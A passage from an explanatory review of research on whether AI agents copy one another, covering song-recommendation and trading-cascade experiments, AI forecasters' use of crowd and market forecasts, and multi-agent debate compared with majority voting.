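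Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each influence world departed from the independent one. The divergence is the average extra log loss from using the independent world's shares to predict which song will get the next recommendation in an influence world. It is zero if the two worlds have the same shares. Suppose there are two songs, each with half the recommendations in the independent world. If the shares in an influence world are 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.08, and if they are 90% and 10%, it is 0.37. The second shift is twice as large (40 percentage points rather than 20), but its divergence is 4.5 times as high, so ratios of divergences exaggerate differences in how much agents copied.

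The models' average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The ratio fell because ranking the songs affected people much more than it affected the models. People tend to pick from the top of a list even when its order is random, but most of the models didn't.

Models that reason at length before answering copied less. The eight models without this step diverged 2.4 times as far as the five with it under weak influence, and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. With the ranked list, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far as people. Across all 13 models, those with higher scores on a general index of ability tended to diverge less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence.

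The next table shows how strongly two measures correlate with a song's popularity in the influence worlds. One is the song's popularity in the independent world. The other is its popularity among the first 30 agents or people in the same influence world, which Hashemi and colleagues compared with its popularity among everyone who came later.

| Who chose | Independent world, weak | Independent world, strong | First 30, weak | First 30, strong |
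|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | .74 | .56 | .32 | .72 |
| Reasoning models | .74 | .69 | .88 | .88 |
| Other models | .49 | .34 | .87 | .93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .31 | .12 | .79 | 1.00 |

The first 30 agents' choices can predict later ones even without copying, because instances of the same model tend to make similar choices. GPT-5's early choices predicted later ones well under weak influence (.82), but so did the choices in its independent world (.89). Gemma's later agents, by contrast, almost exactly reproduced whatever ranking the first 30 produced, and that ranking had little to do with what Gemma recommends when it isn't shown counts.

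Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether the worlds corrected themselves over time. They split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's song ranking with the independent one. Among people, the later half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. With a ranked list, the average correlation rose from .58 to .66. Among the models, the change went in either direction and averaged close to zero under strong influence. Reasoning models copied less but didn't reliably correct themselves. Some of them had less to correct because their influence worlds had stayed close to the independent one. None of the worlds ran for more than 720 agents.

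No song is the correct answer, so the experiment shows that agents lost their independence but can't show whether copying would make forecasts more or less accurate. Copying may even be sensible here, because an agent that has to recommend songs to others and has seen only 48 titles has some reason to start with the ones that earlier readers liked.

The comparison with people is also loose, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. People listened to music, chose how many songs to try and downloaded the ones they wanted for themselves, while agents read lyrics, always tried four and recommended songs to others. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all the models did the same task. Letting agents pick 12 titles instead of four reduced the copying, but the main patterns remained.

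### Trading on a private signal

Hansen and Lee (2025) found almost the opposite in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the professionals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders each get one turn, and everyone sees the earlier trades and the current price. On its turn, each trader gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad news, that is right 70% of the time. Before the signal arrives, the trader states whether it would buy, sell or do nothing after each color. A trader that would make the same trade after either color is ignoring its signal.

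The experiment had three versions. In the first, the dealer who sets the price knows that every trader has a signal, so the price reflects all earlier trades and a trader should always follow its own signal. In the second, the dealer thinks there is only a 15% chance that any news exists and moves the price slowly, so following the crowd is sometimes profitable. In the third, the price stays at 50, so a trader faces the same choice as in the basic cascade model and should follow the crowd once one side leads by two trades.

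| Decision | People, full price changes | AI, full price changes | People, slow price changes | AI, slow price changes | AI, fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys on good news, sells on bad | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Follows one signal, does nothing on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Makes the same trade either way | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Does nothing either way | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% | 0.2% |
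| Trades against both signals | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

The AI traders relied on their own signals much more than the professionals did, and fell into fewer cascades. The professionals didn't often follow the crowd either, since many of their cascades consisted of doing nothing or trading against it. In Hansen and Lee's 2026 version of the paper, simulations suggest that people followed the crowd in only about 5% of decisions in the first version of the experiment and 6% in the second. The AI traders never followed it in any of the three versions. In the first, whenever they ignored their signals, they traded against the majority.

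They did so because they left the earlier trades out of their calculations. A trader who considers only their own signal values the asset at 70 after good news and 30 after bad news. In one market, after a run of sales had lowered the price to 15.52, an agent reasoned that it should buy even after bad news because 30 was more than 15.52. But the price already reflected the sales, so a trader who combined it with the bad news would value the asset at about 7.

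The same omission made the agents miss chances to profit by following. In one market where the price changed slowly, four traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned to buy after good news and sell after bad news, because it valued the asset at 70 and 30 respectively. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 96 after good news and 83 after bad news, so buying was right in both cases. With a fixed price, following the crowd was worthwhile in 38% of decisions, but the agents never did so.

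These traders' behavior is therefore poor evidence that AI agents pool information well. They avoided being misled mostly because they learned nothing from one another. But like the stubborn people in earlier cascade experiments, they left a useful record, because their trades revealed nearly every signal.

Two changes to the prompt altered the models' behavior. In the first, whenever Hansen and Lee calculated that following the herd was the best choice, they added a line telling the model so. In the version with slow price changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 followed this advice every time, while Nova Pro never bought or sold against its own signal. Across the four models, the share of decisions that correctly followed the herd rose from zero to 47%, and the average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0.

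That result measures obedience more than reasoning, because the prompt gave the models the conclusion. Some of the advice also looks wrong. Three of the models received the advice in every round after the first, but by the paper's own formulas, a trader who has seen a single purchase and then gets bad news should value the asset at about 49 and sell, since the price would be 54. The profit figures depend on the same calculation, so they are doubtful too.

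The second change was to the signals' colors. Using green for good news and red for bad made little difference. With those colors reversed, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 97% to 51% in the version with slow price changes. The instructions stated what each color meant, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet then traded the wrong way every time, so an agent can favor its own evidence and still misread it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four, behaved much as before.

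### What could explain the difference

Newer models can't explain why Hansen and Lee found less copying, because their four models date from 2024 and early 2025. Weaker models copied more in the song experiment, so if only ability mattered, these older trading agents should have been among the heaviest copiers.

List position explains little of the copying. The traders saw no ranked list, and the song agents followed the counts even when the songs were listed in random order. At most, position accounts for some of the extra divergence that appeared when Hashemi and colleagues ranked the songs.

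Payment could matter because a stated payoff defines what counts as a good decision. The song prompt set no such standard, so agents had nothing to weigh popularity against. Agents' desire for money probably doesn't explain any effect of payment. Hansen and Lee told agents in one test that their earnings were worthless and in another that each unit was worth a million pounds, and neither made much difference.

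The most plausible explanation is the private information each agent had. A trader had a signal with a known accuracy of 70%. It could turn that into a value and compare it with the price in one step, whereas learning from the earlier trades took several. A song agent had no measure of quality, and the only number next to each title was its count. In both experiments, the agents relied on whatever number was easiest to use. Li and colleagues withheld percentages from their forecasters because they worried about a similar effect.

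The question format may also have helped the AI traders follow their own signals. Each prompt asked what the agent would do after good news and, right below, what it would do after bad news, which invites two different answers. The human professionals were asked in the same format, but a language model that writes both answers together may be more sensitive to the contrast.

An AI forecaster that reads news documents falls between these two cases. Like the traders, it has private evidence, but nobody tells it how reliable that evidence is, and it can easily use another agent's forecast of 90%. Neither experiment shows whether such an agent would rely more on its own evidence or on other agents' forecasts. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to run the same models on one task and change one feature at a time, for instance by withholding the 70% figure from the traders or giving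 the song agents a private rating of known accuracy.

### Two out of ten, or twenty out of a hundred

The number of others an agent sees also matters. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post, all running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. They prompted each agent to act as a social media user who wants to maximize engagement, and told it how many of the accounts it followed supported the post. When more of those accounts shared the post, the agent got another chance to share it.

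If two of an agent's ten contacts had shared a post, the probability that the agent shared it too was at most 1%. If 20 of its 100 contacts had shared it, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once about 30% of them had, and an agent with 152 contacts once about 10% had. An agent that looks independent in a test with a few peers may therefore copy heavily in a large group.

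Asking agents repeatedly also increases sharing. An agent with a 10% chance of sharing a post each time it sees it has a 41% chance of sharing it within five viewings, and it can't undo the share. An AI team that asks each agent to reconsider after every new announcement, and keeps only the changes in one direction, would have the same problem.

Baumann and Starnini also showed that a group's behavior can be predicted from the decisions of single agents. They asked the model for one agent's decision 200 times for each combination of numbers of contacts and sharers, then used the results to forecast how far a post would spread. The forecasts closely matched the full simulations. Forecasts that assumed only the fraction of sharers mattered usually overestimated the spread. With an average of five contacts per agent, between 6% and 21% of agents had to start a post for it to reach half the network,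 depending on the post.

The experiment used one small model, one prompt and four posts, and as with the songs, there was no correct answer. The agents were told to maximize engagement, which gave them a reason to share what their contacts supported, so the results probably overstate how much agents would copy if they were asked to be accurate.

### Moving together without copying

Agents can crowd onto one choice even when none of them sees what the others are choosing. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) studied this in *Crowded at the Frontier* using the minority game, in which players simultaneously choose side A or B and those on the less popular side win. Each winner gets 1 point and each loser loses 1. Their games had 11 agents, some running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and weaker model. Each agent saw which side had won the last three rounds, its own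 recent choices and payoffs, and its total score.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro agents among the 11 | Average points per round, Pro | Average points per round, Flash-Lite | Pro's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 | – |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – | – |

The better model seemed to help when only one agent had it, though that gain could have been due to chance. With two or three such agents the advantage was gone, and with six they did clearly worse than the Flash-Lite agents. A group made up entirely of the better model did worse than players who all flipped coins, who would lose about 0.25 points per round on average.

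One Pro agent can gain where several can't, because several together outweigh the Flash-Lite agents' slight preference for one side. Chong and colleagues estimate that, after any given history, Flash-Lite agents choose one side about 54% of the time. In their model, a Pro agent chooses the opposite side 74% of the time. Ten Flash-Lite agents give their side an average lead of 0.8 votes, and one Pro agent reduces it by 0.5, so the Pro agent's side usually still has fewer players. Two Pro agents reduce the lead by 0.9, which is more than the 0.7 that nine Flash-Lite agents provide, so the Pro agents are now more often on the crowded side.

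The evidence that Pro detects the other model's leaning is weak, since Pro opposed that leaning in only 54% of its choices. But the loss with six Pro agents doesn't depend on detection, because six players who lean the same way are a majority of 11, whichever side they choose. The choices of any two Pro agents had a correlation of about .24, while those of any two Flash-Lite agents were almost uncorrelated.

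This is a small pilot, with one pair of models and only two or three runs for each row of the table. It also rewards agents for choosing differently from one another, which forecasting does only in contests for a prize. But it shows that hiding agents' current choices from one another doesn't make those choices independent, because copies of a model that see the same public history tend to respond to it in the same way.

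Chong and colleagues tried to make the agents' choices less alike by giving each agent a private random number in every round, which it could use or ignore. With six Pro agents, the correlation between their choices fell from .25 to .09, but they still did worse than the Flash-Lite agents, by 0.24 points per round in a single run. The agents mostly didn't use the number, and their choices matched a simple rule based on it only slightly more often than expected by chance.

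## Do AI forecasters improve when they see other forecasts?

AI forecasters often become more accurate when researchers show them predictions of real events from other models, human crowds or markets. The improvement is largest when the outside source is much better than the model. But the models have tended to use these predictions less well than a fixed rule would.

### Other models' forecasts and reasons

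Schneider and Schramm had groups of three AI forecasters answer 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025, before and after exchanging forecasts and reasons. Diverse groups had one copy each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5. Homogeneous groups had three copies of one model. That model rotated across questions, so each model's groups answered about 67.

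To control what each agent knew, Schneider and Schramm had Gemini condense people's comments on Metaculus into three notes per question. For the question of whether new claims for US unemployment benefits would exceed 220,000 in a certain week in June, the first note gave recent weekly figures, the second covered layoffs and hiring, and the third listed the states with the largest changes. In half of the tests every agent read all three notes, and in the other half each agent read a different one.

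| Group | Notes | Log loss alone | Log loss after the exchange | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Diverse | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Homogeneous | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Homogeneous | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Only one of the four changes is significant, and Schneider and Schramm didn't correct for running four tests. The simplest correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, and this one is 0.017. The other diverse groups gained just as much, but their changes varied twice as much from question to question, and with 202 questions the test could reliably detect only a gain more than twice as large as theirs. Brier scores show the same pattern. Diverse groups probably gain a little, about 4% in log loss, but a replication could easily find no gain.

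The contrast between diverse and homogeneous groups is somewhat stronger evidence. With shared notes, log loss fell by 0.020 in diverse groups and rose by 0.020 in homogeneous ones. That gap is about 2.5 standard errors, judging by the published standard deviations and treating the two sets of changes as independent. However, nearly all of the increase in homogeneous groups came from Gemini. Log loss rose by 0.052 in its groups and by 0.009 in GPT-5's, and fell by 0.002 in Claude's. None of these three changes is significant either, and the result may reflect Gemini Pro 2.5 more than copies in general.

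No group revised its forecasts without seeing anyone else's, so some of the diverse groups' gain could come from the second attempt, as it did in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment. This is less likely because the homogeneous groups also had a second attempt and didn't improve. Agents always saw both the numbers and the reasons, so the design can't separate their effects.

Schneider and Schramm expected the exchange to help most when the notes were divided among the agents, since each would then have information the others lacked. It didn't, apparently because the notes themselves helped little. Among agents forecasting alone in the diverse condition, reading one note lowered log loss by 0.025 and reading all three lowered it by 0.038, but neither improvement was significant. Reading all three notes was only 0.013 better than reading one, so learning about the other two through the exchange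 couldn't have helped much. In the homogeneous condition, the notes made almost no difference.

So the experiment couldn't test whether exchange pools private evidence. It also didn't show that the notes were worthless, because the standard errors on their effects were between 0.035 and 0.039, and their true benefit could have been larger than the whole improvement from the exchange. Schneider and Schramm suggest that the summaries lost too much detail or made the models overconfident. A proper test of pooling needs more questions like the one about Trump and Putin, where one agent's documents were enough to answer the question.

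### The human crowd's number

An older experiment tested the effect of showing a model a forecast without the reasoning behind it. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 to forecast 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. After each forecast, they gave the model the median forecast of the tournament's human participants and asked it to revise its own if appropriate. The prompt warned that single forecasters rarely beat a crowd, but that crowds are sometimes wrong.

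| Model | Brier score alone | After seeing the human median | Plain average of model and human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Seeing the human forecast improved accuracy by 17% for GPT-4 and 28% for Claude 2. But averaging the human and model forecasts would have been more accurate, and the difference was significant for both models.

Schoenegger and colleagues found that models moved further when they started further from the crowd, with correlations of .88 and .87 between the size of the gap and the size of the move. These correlations measure how consistently the models weighted the crowd's forecast, not whether they gave it the right weight. A model that always gave the crowd a weight of 20% would have a correlation of 1, and so would one that always gave it 80%. If both models forecast 70% and the crowd forecast 40%, the first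 would revise to 64% and the second to 46%, while the plain average is 55%.

An identity helps narrow this down. If a forecast gives a fixed weight *w* to the crowd and the rest to the model, then

**Brier score = (1 − *w*) × model's score + *w* × crowd's score − *w*(1 − *w*) × *D***

where *D* is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. As *w* rises from 0 to 1, the score follows a U-shaped curve. If the models had given the crowd a fixed weight above one half and done worse than the plain average, they would have been past the bottom of the curve, and the crowd's number alone would have scored worse than their revised forecasts did. If the crowd scored better than 0.14, both models gave it too little weight, or gave it weight on the wrong questions. The published averages don't settle which happened.

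Either way, the models' judgment about when to defer made their forecasts worse. They could follow the crowd closely on questions where it probably knew more and give it less weight elsewhere, but a formula that ignored the content of the questions was more accurate.

### Market prices in the prompt

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests newer models in a similar way on a larger scale. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, and half of them come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On one leaderboard, models see the market's forecast from ten days before their own is due, and on another they don't.

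In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had the best score of any model on the market questions, even though newer models had joined the benchmark. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explained in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that it was mostly copying the market prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of .994 with those prices. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation was half a percentage point. They noted that a forecaster with internet access could have done better by copying prices that were ten days newer.

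ForecastBench also runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on a forecasting forum, compared 2,916 matched pairs from 30 such runs and found that the price helped in 29 of the runs. ForecastBench's score is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), after adjusting for question difficulty, and higher is better. The last column below converts it back to a Brier score.

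| Forecast on market questions | ForecastBench score | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The price they saw, unchanged | 70.9 | 0.085 |

Seeing the market price more than halved the models' error, but submitting the price unchanged would have been more accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues also found that a simple rule beat the models' own updates, though the winning rule was different. By the identity above, a plain average of two forecasts beats the better one only if *D* is more than twice the difference between their scores. Here, the models and the market would typically have to differ by about 55 percentage points, which is implausible. When a model has almost no information that the market lacks, the best weight on its own forecast is close to zero. When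 the two are similarly accurate, equal weights are a good guess. A designer can learn which case applies only from a track record.

Copying also makes an agent's individual score a poor guide to what it adds to a group. An agent that repeats the price looks accurate but gives no new information to someone who already has the price. Dominus estimates that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard were no more accurate than the price ForecastBench shows.

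A stricter test compared 527 entries with the price on the day the forecasts were due. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were reliably worse than that price and none was reliably better. The comparison slightly favors the price, which is ten days newer than the one in the prompt. The two entries that came closest to beating the due-date price were a system from the company Cassi AI and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, who had also seen the prices.

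### Independent ensembles against a live market

A market's price results from many people responding to one another's announcements, so an independent ensemble of AI models is a natural comparison.

Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) also took the median forecast of 12 models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and several smaller ones, on the same 31 questions. It scored 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median of a crowd of 925 people (lower is better). With so few questions, the test could establish only that the two scores were within about 0.08 of each other, a margin larger than the gap between the models' score and the score from always forecasting 50%. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, so including the weaker models made the median worse.

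Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several small open models, to forecast 254 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, without web search. For 208 of the questions, he compared each model with the market price on the date its training data ended, so that traders had no later news than the model. Every model was less accurate than the market, with Brier scores 1.6 to 2.6 times as high. The plain average of all 15 models' forecasts scored 0.266, and the market scored 0.132.

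The figure for the average overstates the market's advantage. It uses prices from August 2025, the latest training cutoff among the 15 models, although some models' training data ended one or two years earlier. About three-quarters of the questions had already resolved by then, so the market's forecasts on those were its closing prices. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is fairer, because only 27 of the 208 questions had resolved when its training data ended in September 2024. GPT-5.4 still did much worse than the market, scoring 0.347 against 0.204.

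Douven attributes the market's lead to traders who pool dispersed knowledge and react to one another's estimates. That may be part of it, but traders could also read the news and look things up, while the models had to "think briefly" and answer in a few hundred words. Measuring how much the traders' interaction contributed would require giving the models the same news, then comparing models that see one another's forecasts with models that don't. Douven suggests the second step but didn't run it.

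Douven's other main finding is that trained methods combine independent forecasts better than a plain average does. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training had ended, the plain average scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A logistic regression, which learned how much weight to put on each model from 160 older questions, scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. Douven calls this crowd wisdom, since the regression put more weight on models whose errors differed from the others' than on models that were accurate by themselves. But only the regression beat 0.25, and only barely. Much of the improvement could come from pulling overconfident forecasts back towards 50%.

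Models that answer from memory have little information about future events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models in the same way on 3,000 questions from the market site Polymarket. On questions that resolved in the second half of 2025 or later, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while a constant forecast equal to the overall share of yes answers scored 0.216. The newer Claude models were no better than the older ones. Pooling independent forecasts can improve accuracy only a little when the models have so little information and their errors are strongly correlated. The best AI forecasters search for current information before they answer.

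### The best AI forecasters in late 2026

When Bastani and colleagues wrote in October 2025, superforecasters still led every model on ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.081 against GPT-4.5's 0.101. They projected that models would catch up in November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and that Cassi's ranked above them on market questions. The human forecasts date from 2024, so this comparison relies on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions. The Institute planned a new human round for the autumn.

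Competitions on current questions, where people and AI systems face each other directly, show similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reported in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds such agents, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind. An AI then won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

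Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems in its own tournaments for AI.

| Period | AI team's score relative to the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of zero would mean the teams were equally accurate. Wilson (2026) reported on December 1, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The strongest individuals still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals ranked above every AI system. Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are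 about six months behind the specialized systems.

Schneider and Schramm's questions come from the quarter with the AI team's worst result, so the 4% gain they found was for agents much weaker than today's best. A stronger forecaster may have less to learn from its peers, or be better at telling a good argument from a bad one. Nobody has repeated the experiment with the systems of late 2026.

The leading systems don't settle the question either, because their builders don't enter matched versions with and without announcements. Cassi's system searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyze the reasoning and write the final forecast. This use of an aggregator resembles the method that did worse than a simple average in *AIA Forecaster*. Either the models have become better aggregators since then, or Cassi's advantage comes from its research.

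In Wilson's results, a group's accuracy depended heavily on whose forecasts it pooled. The team of the ten best AI systems trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, and a team of all 274 trailed them by 12.08.

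## Does discussion help or harm teams of AI agents?

A forecast can take months to resolve, and even a good one can turn out wrong by chance. Many researchers therefore test discussion on questions with known answers, such as arithmetic problems and exam questions, so they can count how often an agent abandons a right answer and how often it corrects a wrong one.

### The standard procedure

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that most later studies use. The procedure is called debate, although the agents don't have to take sides.

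1. Several copies of a model answer the question separately and explain their reasoning.
2. Each copy reads the others' responses and writes an updated response of its own.
3. The copies repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

In one problem, a chest held 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of ChatGPT guessed that there were 40 rubies and answered 225 gems. Another calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After reading the second copy's solution, the first corrected the rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. A round later, it agreed on 595.

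Du and colleagues used three copies and two rounds of debate for their main results.

| Method | Arithmetic | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One copy that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Majority vote without discussion | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Debate's gain over the vote was large for arithmetic, but for the school problems it was about the size of the margins of error. Debate also had an advantage because each copy answered more than once. Prompts that made the copies trust their own solutions more led to longer debates and better answers.

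### Debate against a vote

Later studies compared debate with voting more fairly. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested several forms of debate among five agents against a simple majority vote on the agents' first answers. With Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the vote averaged 76.9% accuracy across seven benchmarks, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a single agent 72.1%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. Debate did worst on arithmetic. Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time there, but when every agent saw all the others' answers, accuracy was 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after five.

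Choi and colleagues also built a model of why debate might not improve accuracy. Each agent starts with some imaginary votes for each answer, and adds a vote for each answer it sees from another agent. If an agent starts with three votes for the right answer and two for a wrong one, it answers correctly 60% of the time. If it then sees five answers from similar agents, on average three are right and two are wrong, so it has six votes against four, which is still 60%. Some agents see more right answers than this and others see fewer, but the average accuracy doesn't change.

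If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer without changing their average accuracy, the group is right only 60% of the time. But the model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them, so it can't show that reasons are useless.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which covers 23 small models, compared debate with a vote that used the same number of responses. Three agents debating over three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on the three benchmarks that left room for improvement. The advantage disappeared against a vote among nine separate answers from the same model. Debate also processed 3.4 times as much text, because agents reread one another's responses in every round.

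*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is the broad comparison most favourable to debate, and covers nine models on 13 benchmarks. On the text benchmarks, three agents debating for two rounds beat a vote of five by 0.5 to 1.3 points for four of the five models, and lost by 0.2 points for the fifth. The gain was much larger in a few cases, such as a set of visual puzzles on which one vision model scored 54.2% with debate and 43.2% with a vote. A different method, in which one agent was told to oppose the other, did worse on average than a single agent for all five text models.

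Li, Duan and colleagues then read 100 failed debates to find out what went wrong. In 65, the agents reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions. In 17, an agent gave the right answer but the final selection missed it. The other 18 included cases in which a right agent gave in to a wrong majority, and cases in which the discussion became repetitive or lost its format. So at most 18% of these failures came from a right agent giving in. Shared mistakes were much more common, but copies of one model share many mistakes before any discussion, and a transcript can't show what the agents would have answered alone.

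### Abandoning right answers and repairing wrong ones

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten kinds of three-agent team from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared each team's majority vote before discussion with its vote after two rounds of it. On commonsense questions, accuracy fell for all ten teams, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. It fell for seven teams on exam questions and for four on school maths problems.

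Teams of weak models lost the most accuracy. A team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on the exam questions, while three copies of GPT-4o mini changed by less than a point on every test. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error, since each figure comes from five samples of 100 questions. In many teams, accuracy kept falling as the debate went on.

When agents switched between right and wrong answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no one else on its team had the same answer. Wynn and colleagues also told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer, but this didn't reduce the number of right answers the agents abandoned.

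In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured both kinds of switch in teams of ten copies over three rounds. They also ran teams in which each copy revised its answer without seeing the others'. The maths problems in the table used unusually large numbers, and the exam questions came from hard subjects such as college physics.

| Model and test | Abandoned a right answer | Repaired a wrong answer | Group accuracy, discussion | Group accuracy, revising alone |
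|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 6.9% | 18.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, maths | 70.0% | 10.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 10.9% | 8.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, exam | 12.9% | 18.9% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, exam | 14.8% | 17.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam | 21.4% | 15.8% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Discussion did worse than revising alone in all six comparisons, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text.

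The repair rate is measured among agents that are wrong, and the rate of abandoning right answers among agents that are right. If both rates stayed constant from round to round, the share of agents with the right answer would move towards the repair rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is 73% for Qwen on the maths problems and 13% for Ministral.

A third set of teams read reasoning about unrelated problems. On the maths problems, Qwen did better with this text (63.2%) than with its peers' work on the same question (58.8%). Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the unrelated solutions may have shown useful methods. The agents also saw only short extracts of one another's reasoning, so these results don't show the effect of sharing full explanations.

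Bertalanič and Fortuna also stress how often a team got a question wrong even though at least one agent had the right answer. For Ministral on the exam questions, at least one agent was right on 81% of questions, while the team was right on 62%. This gap is weak evidence that the teams discarded knowledge, because if ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time.

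### Would the agents have changed their minds anyway?

Language models often give a different answer when asked the same question again. Suppose an agent answers correctly 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. If a researcher shows it other agents' answers and asks again, it will on average change 40% of its right answers to wrong ones and 60% of its wrong answers to right ones, even if the other answers have no effect on it. The rate at which agents abandon right answers after discussion therefore means little unless the researcher also measures how often they do so when reconsidering alone.

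In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, 1,040 of which had complete data. Each copy answered those 1,040 again in three separate tests, starting each time from its original answer. In the first test it saw nothing from the other copies, in the second it saw their answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasons.

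| What an agent saw before answering again | Changed its answer | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Group accuracy, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | – | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Nothing from the others | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Others' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Others' answers and reasons | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

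In the second test, where agents saw other agents' answers, 55% of the changes came from agents that had also changed their answers when they reconsidered alone in the first test. Without the first test, a researcher would have attributed all the changes to the other agents' answers. Among agents that kept their answers when reconsidering alone, 29% switched to a peer's answer after seeing it.

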